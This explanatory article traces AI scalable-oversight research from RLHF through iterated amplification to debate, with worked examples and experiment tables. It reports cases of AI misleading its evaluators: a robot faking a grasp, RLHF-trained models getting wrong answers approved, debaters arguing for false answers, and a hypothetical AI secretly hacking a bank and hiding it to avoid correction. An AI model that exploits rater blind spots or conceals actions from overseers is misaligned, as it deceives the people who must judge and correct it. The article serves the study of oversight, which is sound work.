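# How AI oversight research moved from iterated amplification to debate, AI-written critiques and weak-to-strong generalization

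## Supervising AI whose work people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research that deals with supervising AI on tasks too hard for an unaided person to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training. They were mainly concerned with a shortage of time. A person could judge any one piece of the system's work in a few hours, but could not do so for every training example. By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to human ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More time may not help a person judge the work of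 such a system.

Much of the early work took place at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both were looking for a way to train AI on work that people cannot check. For example, a city might ask an AI system for a new transit plan of several hundred pages, with routes, timetables, a fleet, a budget and a ridership forecast. During training, somebody has to tell the system whether the plan was any good, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the design of a complicated transit system as an example of a task that people can neither perform nor judge.

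### How human judgments become a training signal

A machine learning system improves by following a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. For a few tasks, such as playing Go or sorting a list, a program can compute this signal by counting the score or checking the order. For most others, a person must either demonstrate the task or judge the system's attempts. For example, no program scores a transit plan, and few people could write one good enough to use as a demonstration, so a person has to judge the system's plans.

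Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into a training signal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The method uses two neural networks, a policy that chooses what to do and a reward model that predicts what the person will like. While reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward, the person compares new pairs of clips and the reward model updates to fit all the comparisons so far.

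Suppose that raters compare transit plans instead of clips. The reward model gives each plan a number *r*, and those numbers imply a probability that a rater will prefer plan A to plan B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the prediction rises to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices. (In the original experiments, *r* was a sum over the moments of a clip, and the researchers allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.) The reward model can then score thousands of plans without a person reading them.

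Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the backflip it produced was less elegant. People could now train a system to do things that they could recognise but could not do or specify themselves.

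### Where the signal fails

The numbers in the formula are fitted to what raters prefer, which is what looks good to them, and not to whether a plan is good. For example, the ridership forecasts in some plans might mistakenly count each passenger who changes buses as two passengers. Those plans would appear to carry more riders for the same money. A rater with half an hour sees a clean map and an impressive total, and prefers them. The reward model then learns to score such plans highly, and the policy learns to produce more of them, even if no one intends to deceive the rater.

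Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused kinds of reward. The oracle reward is what the trainers actually want, here a plan that would serve the city. The human reward is the rating a person gives with ordinary limits on time and attention. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating, and it is the only one that training directly increases. RLHF works well when all three agree, but when the human rating differs from the oracle reward, the proxy reward reproduces the error and training pushes the model to exploit it.

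OpenAI encountered a small case of this in 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help evaluators estimate depth, but someone had to notice the problem first. Raters may be unable to notice a double-counted forecast deep in a transit plan.

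It is less certain how much ordinary RLHF teaches language models to mislead. Wen and colleagues tried to measure this with people who had three minutes to judge answers about long reading passages, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, these evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, while correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A rebuttal in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was never given the passage. When the critics repaired one of the three experiments and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%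 during training. They did not repeat the human trials. The missing text cannot fully explain the original effect, because the effect did not reappear when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the evidence for how strong its effect is in practice.

The worry about future systems is that AI takes on harder tasks as it improves, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it (*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*). The Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate*, a slide deck from OpenAI's researchers, shows the consequence as two curves, the reward a person would predict and the actual reward, which diverge as AI passes the human level. In July 2024, AI had not yet reached that point for most everyday work. Leike (2024), in *Scaling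 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judged that hired raters could usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good.

The difficulty also varies within a single task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. For example, working out how many buses the timetable needs is a crisp task, while judging whether the plan treats the outer suburbs fairly is a fuzzy one. People can judge many fuzzy tasks well, so the danger comes from tasks they systematically misjudge, where additional raters repeat the same error.

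### Four responses

Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI's researchers worked on four ways of dealing with this. Iterated amplification splits the task. A person who cannot judge the whole plan may be able to name its parts, give the forecast and the timetable to separate AI assistants, and combine their answers. A model is then trained on what such a team produces. In debate, two AIs argue about the plan before a human judge until they reach a point the judge can settle, such as a single table in the forecast. With AI-written critiques, a model points out flaws without an opponent, and the person decides whether the flaws are real. Weak-to-strong generalization does not try to improve the person's ratings. It relies on a strong model to infer from these imperfect labels what the raters were trying to reward, and so to outperform them.

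Researchers differ on whether all of this counts as scalable oversight. Leike, like Bowkis and colleagues, uses the term only for methods that improve the evaluation itself, and treats generalization as an alternative. The term covers both in its broader sense of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

Methods that help the evaluator assume that it is usually easier to tell whether something is good than to make it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, explicitly assumes this for many tasks, but not all. Its proposed method, recursive reward modelling, depends on the assumption at every step. People train AI assistants from feedback, the assistants help them evaluate a more capable system, and that system helps them evaluate the next.

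Jan Leike, who led that work and later moved to OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. His most relevant example is academic peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

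That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on 62.5% of them. Committees that share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong decision. The example still shows that evaluators can learn something about a piece of work with much less effort than it took to produce, which is all the premise requires.

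Checking work is not always easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions, where anyone can answer "yes" but checking that answer may be as hard as solving the problem. They reply that checking is again easier than producing the work if the evaluator also demands an explanation. In his essay, Leike adds forgery and encryption, which are designed to be easy to produce and hard to check, and concedes that work made to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He also leaves open how far checking remains easier when the evaluator cannot try the thing out, for example when testing a forecast would require building a transit network.

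The premise is also only that checking is easier than producing the work. If the transit plan would take a human team 10,000 hours to write and 500 to check, checking is twenty times easier but still far beyond a rater with half an hour. AI assistance is supposed to close that remaining gap, and it can help because errors are easier to confirm than to find. A rater might have to read the whole plan to find the double-counted passengers, but could confirm the error in a few minutes if given the page number. No single page can show that a plan has no serious flaw, so the rater must then trust that the assistant would have found one if it existed.

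### The order of events, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI published its debate proposal, *AI safety via debate*, on 3 May 2018, more than five months before the amplification paper of 22 October, so this was not a sequence in which each method replaced the last. The amplification announcement refers to debate as earlier work with features in common, and the slide deck presents the two side by side.

Researchers also moved between organizations. OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, an author of both 2018 announcements, was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a new project. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, led alignment research at the company until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind the same year, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), and later led its Superalignment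 team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Geoffrey Irving, Amodei's co-author on the debate announcement, led teams at OpenAI and then at DeepMind, according to his *Why I joined AISI*. He later joined the British government's AI institute, a move he dates in *Reflections on AISI*.

Kahn (2024) reported the end of the Superalignment team in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and Fortune (2024) listed the researchers who left afterwards. For the two main papers on critiques, the table relies on the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

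| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues define scalable oversight | *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish their RLHF method | Christiano and colleagues |
| May 2018 | OpenAI proposes debate | OpenAI |
| October 2018 | OpenAI publishes its amplification paper | OpenAI |
| November 2018 | DeepMind proposes recursive reward modelling | Leike and colleagues |
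| December 2020 | OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure | OpenAI |
| 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI; Leike joins it | Axios; AXRP |
| 2022 | Saunders and colleagues show that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* |
| November 2022 | Anthropic researchers publish an experimental design for studying scalable oversight | Bowman and colleagues |
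| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team | Kahn |
| December 2023 | The team publishes its weak-to-strong paper; Irving leaves DeepMind | Kahn; *Reflections on AISI* |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resign; OpenAI disbands the team | Kahn |
| 2024 | McAleese and colleagues extend AI critiques to computer code | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* |
| By August 2024 | Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman leave OpenAI | Fortune |

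### What "abandoned" can mean

Saying that a laboratory abandoned a line of research may mean that an experiment refuted it, that nobody there works on it any more, or that it became part of other work. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

In the textbook case, scientists abandon an idea because it has been refuted. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an aether carried light waves until, as Bowkis and colleagues recall, Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, it reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people, and Kahn's sources said that management had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. The loss of staff and the reported refusals concern the organisation and have no bearing on whether weak-to-strong generalization works.

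Absorption is harder to establish, because a technique may survive after its name disappears. According to Quartz, OpenAI said its other research efforts would take over the Superalignment team's work, but only later papers or training methods could show that they did. As late as October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This is some, but not strong, evidence against absorption, because companies need not publish how they train their products.

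A stricter standard is useful for refutation. A negative result is decisive when a method fails a fair test of its central claim and its own advocates accept that failure as grounds for stopping. The dispute over Wen and colleagues shows why the test must first be fair. A model that never sees the passage cannot learn to answer questions about it, whatever the merits of RLHF. The test must also address the central claim. In 2018 OpenAI considered language models too weak to debate in ordinary language, so a failed debate between them would have revealed little about debate between strong models.

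The requirement that advocates accept the result is the right one for explaining why researchers stopped, because a result they did not believe, or did not think important, cannot have been their reason. It is also the requirement most open to objection, since a stubborn advocate might never accept the result, and a method could have failed long before its inventor admitted it. Researchers may have had other good reasons to stop, such as cost or a more promising method, but those leave the original claim untested.

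## Iterated amplification and its first experiments, 2016 to 2018

Paul Christiano worked out the idea behind iterated amplification in blog posts more than two years before OpenAI published experiments on it. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) proposed a way to improve a weak question-answering system without first defining a good answer to every question. A person uses the weak system as an assistant, spends more time on the question than the system would, and gives whatever answer they can reach with its help.

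In Christiano's example, someone asks the system whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and it cannot answer. A person with twenty seconds to spare instead asks it how solubility is measured, and how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre of water. The system gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Christiano called this step capability amplification.

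Amplification is slow because every question takes a person's time and several calls to the system. The second half of the method, distillation, therefore trains a single, faster system to give the team's answers directly. The new system replaces the old assistant, a person works with several copies of it, and their joint answers train the next one. Cotra (2018) named this loop in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, abbreviated as IDA.

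### HCH, the ideal behind the method

Christiano had described the ideal end point of this loop in January 2016. Imagine that a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) stands for a person H working with copies of a system X, then HCH is a system that amplification leaves unchanged:

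$$\mathrm{HCH} = \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(\mathrm{HCH})$$

An appendix to *Capability amplification* explains how repeated amplification approaches this ideal. The process starts with a system that answers nothing. Amplifying it once gives the equivalent of a person working alone, and amplifying it again gives the equivalent of a person who can consult people working alone. Each further round adds a layer. If everyone asks three questions, a tree with ten layers below the top contains 88,573 people. Nobody could hire that many for every question, but the training loop needs only one layer at a time. In each round, one person asks three questions of a model that has already learned to do the work of the layers below.

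In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Zhu (2018) writes that HCH is meant to capture what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for as long as they liked. Zhu distinguishes two versions. In weak HCH, people can only pass questions down the tree and answers back up. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and share memory, so that knowledge can build up over time. By 2018 Christiano meant the strong version when he wrote "HCH", though most readers still took it to mean the weak one.

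### The training algorithm

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the idea into an algorithm for training a model to answer questions. The expert H receives a question, puts a subquestion to the model X, reads the answer, and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer, and X learns to predict that answer from the original question alone.

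Training X this way would take far more answers than a person could give, so the researchers added a second model, H′, which imitates the person. H′ only has to learn which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers. This should take many fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system stores every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
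2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At first X answers at random, so H gets nonsense answers to subquestions and can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then rely on X for simple subquestions and give good answers to slightly harder questions, which X learns next. X's training target keeps changing, because X is trained to match a team that includes copies of itself, and the team improves whenever X does. H′ also has to keep training, since a person responds differently to useful subanswers than to nonsense.

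This works only as long as the team outperforms X. The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. They point out that the team can be very inefficient, because even a small improvement gives X something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to divide among people working in parallel, and the team has no office politics to manage.

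### A worked example

In one of the tasks, the model learns to apply a permutation many times. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to exactly one item in the same set, and σ⁵(1) is where you end up if you start at 1 and apply the rule five times. Take the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→6→1. To find σ⁵(1), H uses a rule for odd powers, here with *k* = 2:

$$\sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))\big)$$

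To find σ⁵(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 3, then asks for σ²(3) and gets 5. H then looks up the last step, σ(5) = 6. The system stores "σ⁵(1) = 6" as a training example, although X only had to compute two steps at a time. X learned to do that earlier, from questions that H could answer with lookups alone.

Once X has learned fifth powers, H can find σ¹⁰(1) by asking for σ⁵(1) = 6 and then σ⁵(6) = 5. The highest power X can compute roughly doubles at each level. Lookups alone are enough for the second and third powers, and four more levels reach the 63rd, the highest in the task. After training, X answers such questions without asking subquestions. It may not have learned the doubling rule, because training rewards only the right answer, however X reaches it.

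Suppose instead that X wrongly answers that σ²(1) is 4. H then asks for σ²(4), gets 6, looks up σ(6), and stores the wrong answer, 1. The system has no answer key to check against, so X trains on the mistake. X eventually improves because the lookups are always right, and correct answers for low powers lead to correct answers for higher ones. Some errors still build up. If X answers 95% of second-power questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, H gets two correct subanswers only about 90% of the time.

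Christiano and colleagues found in their experiment that the team at each level was slightly less accurate than X was on the level below, and that X was less accurate than the team it imitated. To keep training stable, they used a running average of recent versions of X to answer the subquestions.

### Learning without a score

The loop closely resembles Expert Iteration, the kind of training used for AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search program explores where they lead, and the network learns to imitate the search. The improved network then makes the search stronger. The training has an external objective, which is to win the game.

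Iterated amplification has no external objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human, H, splits up a question and combines the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person comparing two transit designs by asking about usefulness, cost and risk. They note that combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable. The model, X, is supposed to learn these judgments along with the facts.

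This makes the method suitable for tasks that nobody can score, but it also removes an outside check on errors. A Go program that picks up a bad habit will lose games, but a transit planner trained by amplification has only H's judgment to correct it. Debate is an alternative way to work through the same tree of questions, in which the debaters answer the subquestions themselves.

### Five toy tasks

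Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five small computing problems. In each, X received a large set of facts, such as all the connections in a network, and answered questions about it. H saw only the few facts it requested, as a person might consult single pages of a long design document. A program stood in for H, and the last column shows how often the researchers had to call it during training.

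| Task | Question for X | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 steps? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | 20,000 |
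| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | 24,000 |

Some of the tasks split into subquestions more neatly than others. In wildcard search, H replaces the first unknown digit of a pattern with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results. In shortest path, which splits less neatly, H looks for the first step of a route by asking X that same question, getting a second suggestion from X or from a random neighbouring point, and keeping whichever seems closer to the goal. This procedure would call itself forever if run as an ordinary program, but it works as a source of training examples because each round can improve slightly on the last.

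The experiments compared amplification with supervised learning on the true answers. X learned all five tasks by amplification, with at worst a modest slowdown. The goal was to match supervised learning, since amplification worked without access to those answers.

The two methods differed most in how much the expert had to provide. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a call to H shows how to split a question or combine subanswers, while a label gives the solution to a whole problem. X still trained on a huge number of examples, which X and H′ generated. Christiano and colleagues expect decompositions to remain easier to learn than full solutions in realistic tasks, though they expect those tasks to need many more calls to H.

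Saving expert effort required more computation. To produce each training answer, the researchers ran X and H′ between 3 and 10 times each. X trained on each answer about 10 times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them, and the total per question roughly doubled. The researchers generated the answers on a separate machine while X trained, so training took no longer.

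### What the experiments did not test

The most important simplification was replacing the human expert with a program. Christiano and colleagues state that their experiments give no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. The rule for σ⁵ is a mathematical identity, so correct subanswers always combine into a correct answer. No such identity is known for transit plans, so a person could receive correct answers about cost, ridership and risk and still combine them badly, or forget to ask about the outer suburbs.

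Three other simplifications made the test easier. All the tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could measure accuracy, but this also meant that humans could check every answer. X learned by copying the team's answers, whereas the researchers suspected that many important applications would use the team to train a reward model, as in RLHF. The training questions already included every kind of subquestion that H would ask. In a realistic task, the designers would have to anticipate those subquestions, because X cannot help with kinds of questions it has not been trained on.

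The experiments showed that the training loop can work. X could have kept relearning its own mistakes without improving, but it did not. OpenAI described the idea as in its very early stages. It said it had left people out of the experiments to avoid complications and planned to include them later.

### Early objections

The hardest questions about amplification concerned the part that the program had replaced. Christiano had raised one of them in 2016. In his example, copies of a person who has never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy works for only a single day. A day may be too short for any copy to learn the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, and they would have to explain correctly a theory that none of them individually understood. Christiano called this a hard problem, and thought at the time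 that capability amplification was unlikely to be a good research direction for machine learning researchers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed the same point in March 2018. His example was a technique for training neural networks that depends on second derivatives and has no everyday metaphor to explain it. He could not see how people who started out knowing only arithmetic, and had one day each, could together invent the technique unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program. Christiano replied that he expected amplification to do even harder things, and that the obvious way to settle the matter was an experiment, though the experiment needed here was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

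Yudkowsky also saw a danger in giving each participant so little understanding of the whole. If good people operate the parts of a machine that none of them understands, their goodness has no influence on what the machine does. In Zhu's example of how this could go wrong, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes raising the number of views, and another group, unaware of the original purpose, does so by counting every view three times.

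Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts could behave badly, but argued that bad behaviour comes from specific optimisation pressures. He hoped to make weak, safe agents more capable by combining them without introducing such pressures, but did not yet know how. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and wanted to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

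They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky thought a perfect imitation of a good person would be safe, and considered this a valuable idea. But he expected that only an extremely powerful AI could imitate people that well, and the method was supposed to make such an AI safe in the first place. A rougher imitation might behave harmfully in ways people could not detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and said he was relying on other safeguards, including a stronger AI overseer that could inspect how the new model reached its decisions. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* likewise treats imitation mainly as a way to get a new model started. The 2018 experiments trained X by imitation alone and included none of these safeguards.

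### Knowledge that people cannot take apart

Some abilities are hard to split up because people do not know how they exercise them. Wei Dai, another critic of the proposal, gave translation as an example. A fluent speaker can translate a sentence without being able to state the knowledge they use, and may need to read the whole sentence to use it. Much of that knowledge is lost if ten assistants each see only two words.

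In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might not know French at all and could only suggest looking in a dictionary. He accepted this for the sake of security, because a long, clever message might persuade a person to sabotage the work, while a very short question leaves little room for such an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly chosen questions would contain no successful attack on a careful person, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

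The result would be an "impoverished overseer", a person who answers only the billion most common questions. Christiano hoped that enough of these overseers working together could still reason about anything and recover the lost knowledge from outside sources such as books and experts, but he left open whether they could.

Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argued that the lost knowledge might include what makes the system safe. Corrigibility roughly means being helpful to users while keeping them in control. A corrigible assistant has to notice ambiguous requests and judge what the user would object to, and people may not be able to explain these skills any better than they can explain how they translate. An overseer limited to short questions would take requests too literally. The system could learn the missing skills from outside sources, but Dai saw little advantage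 over ordinary machine learning in that case. Learning from outside experts would also bring back the choice between long exchanges, which could corrupt the experts, and short ones, which would leave out knowledge.

In the discussion that followed, Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence, which he expected a capable system to avoid. In his view, the system would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking to escape correction. He thought it only needed to understand its users well enough that they could keep correcting it. His reply narrows what the small pieces have to preserve, without showing that they do preserve it.

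A related objection concerns flashes of insight. *Intuition*, a later essay, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could hear a difficult problem and immediately give the answer as a continued fraction, with no intermediate steps to hand to an assistant.

Zhu answers that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. He estimates that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2 billion years. This assumes that a person with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and that each step down of 20 points makes the work a hundred times slower. Nobody has measured any of these rates. Even if they are right, it follows only that a proof is possible in principle. For iterated amplification to work, each round of training must also produce noticeably better answers than the last,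 using reasonable resources. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method.

Zhu gives more specific answers for some other intuitive skills. He says a tree of people could play Go by dividing up the possible moves, and could recognise a picture by asking about features that people can name. For translation, he reports Christiano's view that the system may at some point have to rely on statistical patterns that nobody can break down further.

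*Intuition* suggests that the problem affects ordinary thinking as well as genius. People have no access to most of the steps in their own thinking, whether they are catching a ball or recalling that 8 × 5 is 40. Experts have more of these hidden abilities than beginners because they build them up over years of practice. A tree of people who each work briefly could therefore start with an expert's abilities but add few new ones. A trained model such as X might develop intuitions of its own, since it does not have to follow the person's steps. But its training answers would still come from the team, so training would not encourage it to learn answers that the team could not reach.

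By the end of 2018, neither side had evidence about how well people decompose difficult questions. Zhu pointed to Ought, a research organisation that had begun to collect it.

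## The debate proposal and why experiments turned to it, 2018 to 2019

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had meanwhile proposed debate, a method that leaves it to AI to break down a question. In the debate game, which OpenAI published in May 2018, two AI debaters argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the weakest point in the other's case. The judge only has to follow the arguments that the debaters come up with.

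Irving described how he arrived at the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). If people cannot judge an answer, a second model could explain it to them, but if they don't understand the explanation either, they would need a third model to explain that. This chain seemed ridiculous and inefficient to him until DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed how strong a system could become through search in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The chain becomes such a game if the second model looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in those criticisms.

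### The rules of the game

In a debate, two debaters each state an answer to a question, and they may both give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. A single model can play both sides and improve by self-play, as Go programs do. People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate, because training against an opponent's attacks should have taught it to open with an answer that survives them.

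The method depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers hoped that, if this was true, training would settle at an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, and that both would tell the truth there as convincingly as they could. They considered the claim an empirical one that might hold for some judges and questions but not others.

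"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI debaters where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that and now favours Alaska, but Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. She cannot switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

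This debate does not mention beaches, jet lag or the price of the flight. The judge can still learn about them, because Alice wanted to win and would have raised jet lag if she had thought it was a stronger objection. One line of argument therefore gives the judge evidence about all the others, but only if the debaters are good at choosing which to raise. In the online discussion of the OpenAI paper, Wei Dai pointed out that a skilled Alice would not bring up the passport, since she would foresee Bob's reply. Irving called the example overly simple and said that he, too, was dissatisfied with the picture of what a nearly perfect debate would look like.

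The same rules can work when an answer is too long for the judge to read. Suppose each debater submits a transit plan of several hundred pages. If Alice's forecast counts some passengers twice, Bob only has to show the judge the page with that error. The exchange stays short because one successful attack is enough to win, whereas in competitive debating a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered.

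### What debate could settle in theory

To estimate how far such a game could expand the range of problems a judge could decide, the researchers imagined replacing the person with a computer program. They used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge must run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The problems such programs can solve alone form the class P.

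A judge can settle more problems by checking other people's solutions than by working alone. Problems whose solutions are quick to verify, such as very large sudokus, form the class NP. The researchers compared this checking to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the system proposes results and the person only has to recognise a good one.

Debate adds a reply. Alice makes a statement *x* in support of a claim *q*, Bob answers with *y*, and the judge *H* returns 1 if it sides with Alice. She can be sure of winning if

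$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, there is some statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Longer debates alternate more of these steps. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which a perfectly played debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

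Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 26. She gives 15 for the lower half, which is correct, and 11 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. At least one of her new figures must also be too high, so after a few more challenges she has to claim that a particular number, such as 100, is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and test one number. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 steps.

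But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and his co-authors stated these assumptions and called the result an analogy. The result shows that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle if the debaters always find the best move. Beth Barnes, who later worked on debate experiments at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that unbounded debaters were "a totally unreasonable assumption".

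Irving was already worried about this in an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). In his example, Alice claims that there are no black swans, because Bob would have found one. Bob objects that his failure to find one proves little. In theory Alice wins, because an all-powerful Bob would have found any black swan that existed. In practice, there may be a single black swan that Bob is too weak to find. Self-play makes the debaters equally able, but Irving doubted that this was enough, because such a claim is much easier to make than to refute.

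Some simple questions also turn into long debates. Debaters who settle the average height of the world's population by repeatedly splitting it in half need about 33 steps. Irving proposed adding chance to the game. Alice names a figure, the game picks a person at random, and Alice loses points according to the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best move is to give the true average straight away. Irving had only speculative ideas for a harder case, in which a model predicts rain from a general pattern in everything it has seen before. Ordinary machine learning handles such cases well, so a version of debate that could not would struggle to compete.

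### Debating handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful argument, so the researchers tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one neural network to judge the digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels and another to judge it from four. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. In one game described by OpenAI, the liar traces the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the honest debater responds with bright pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

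| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change the lie | Honest wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

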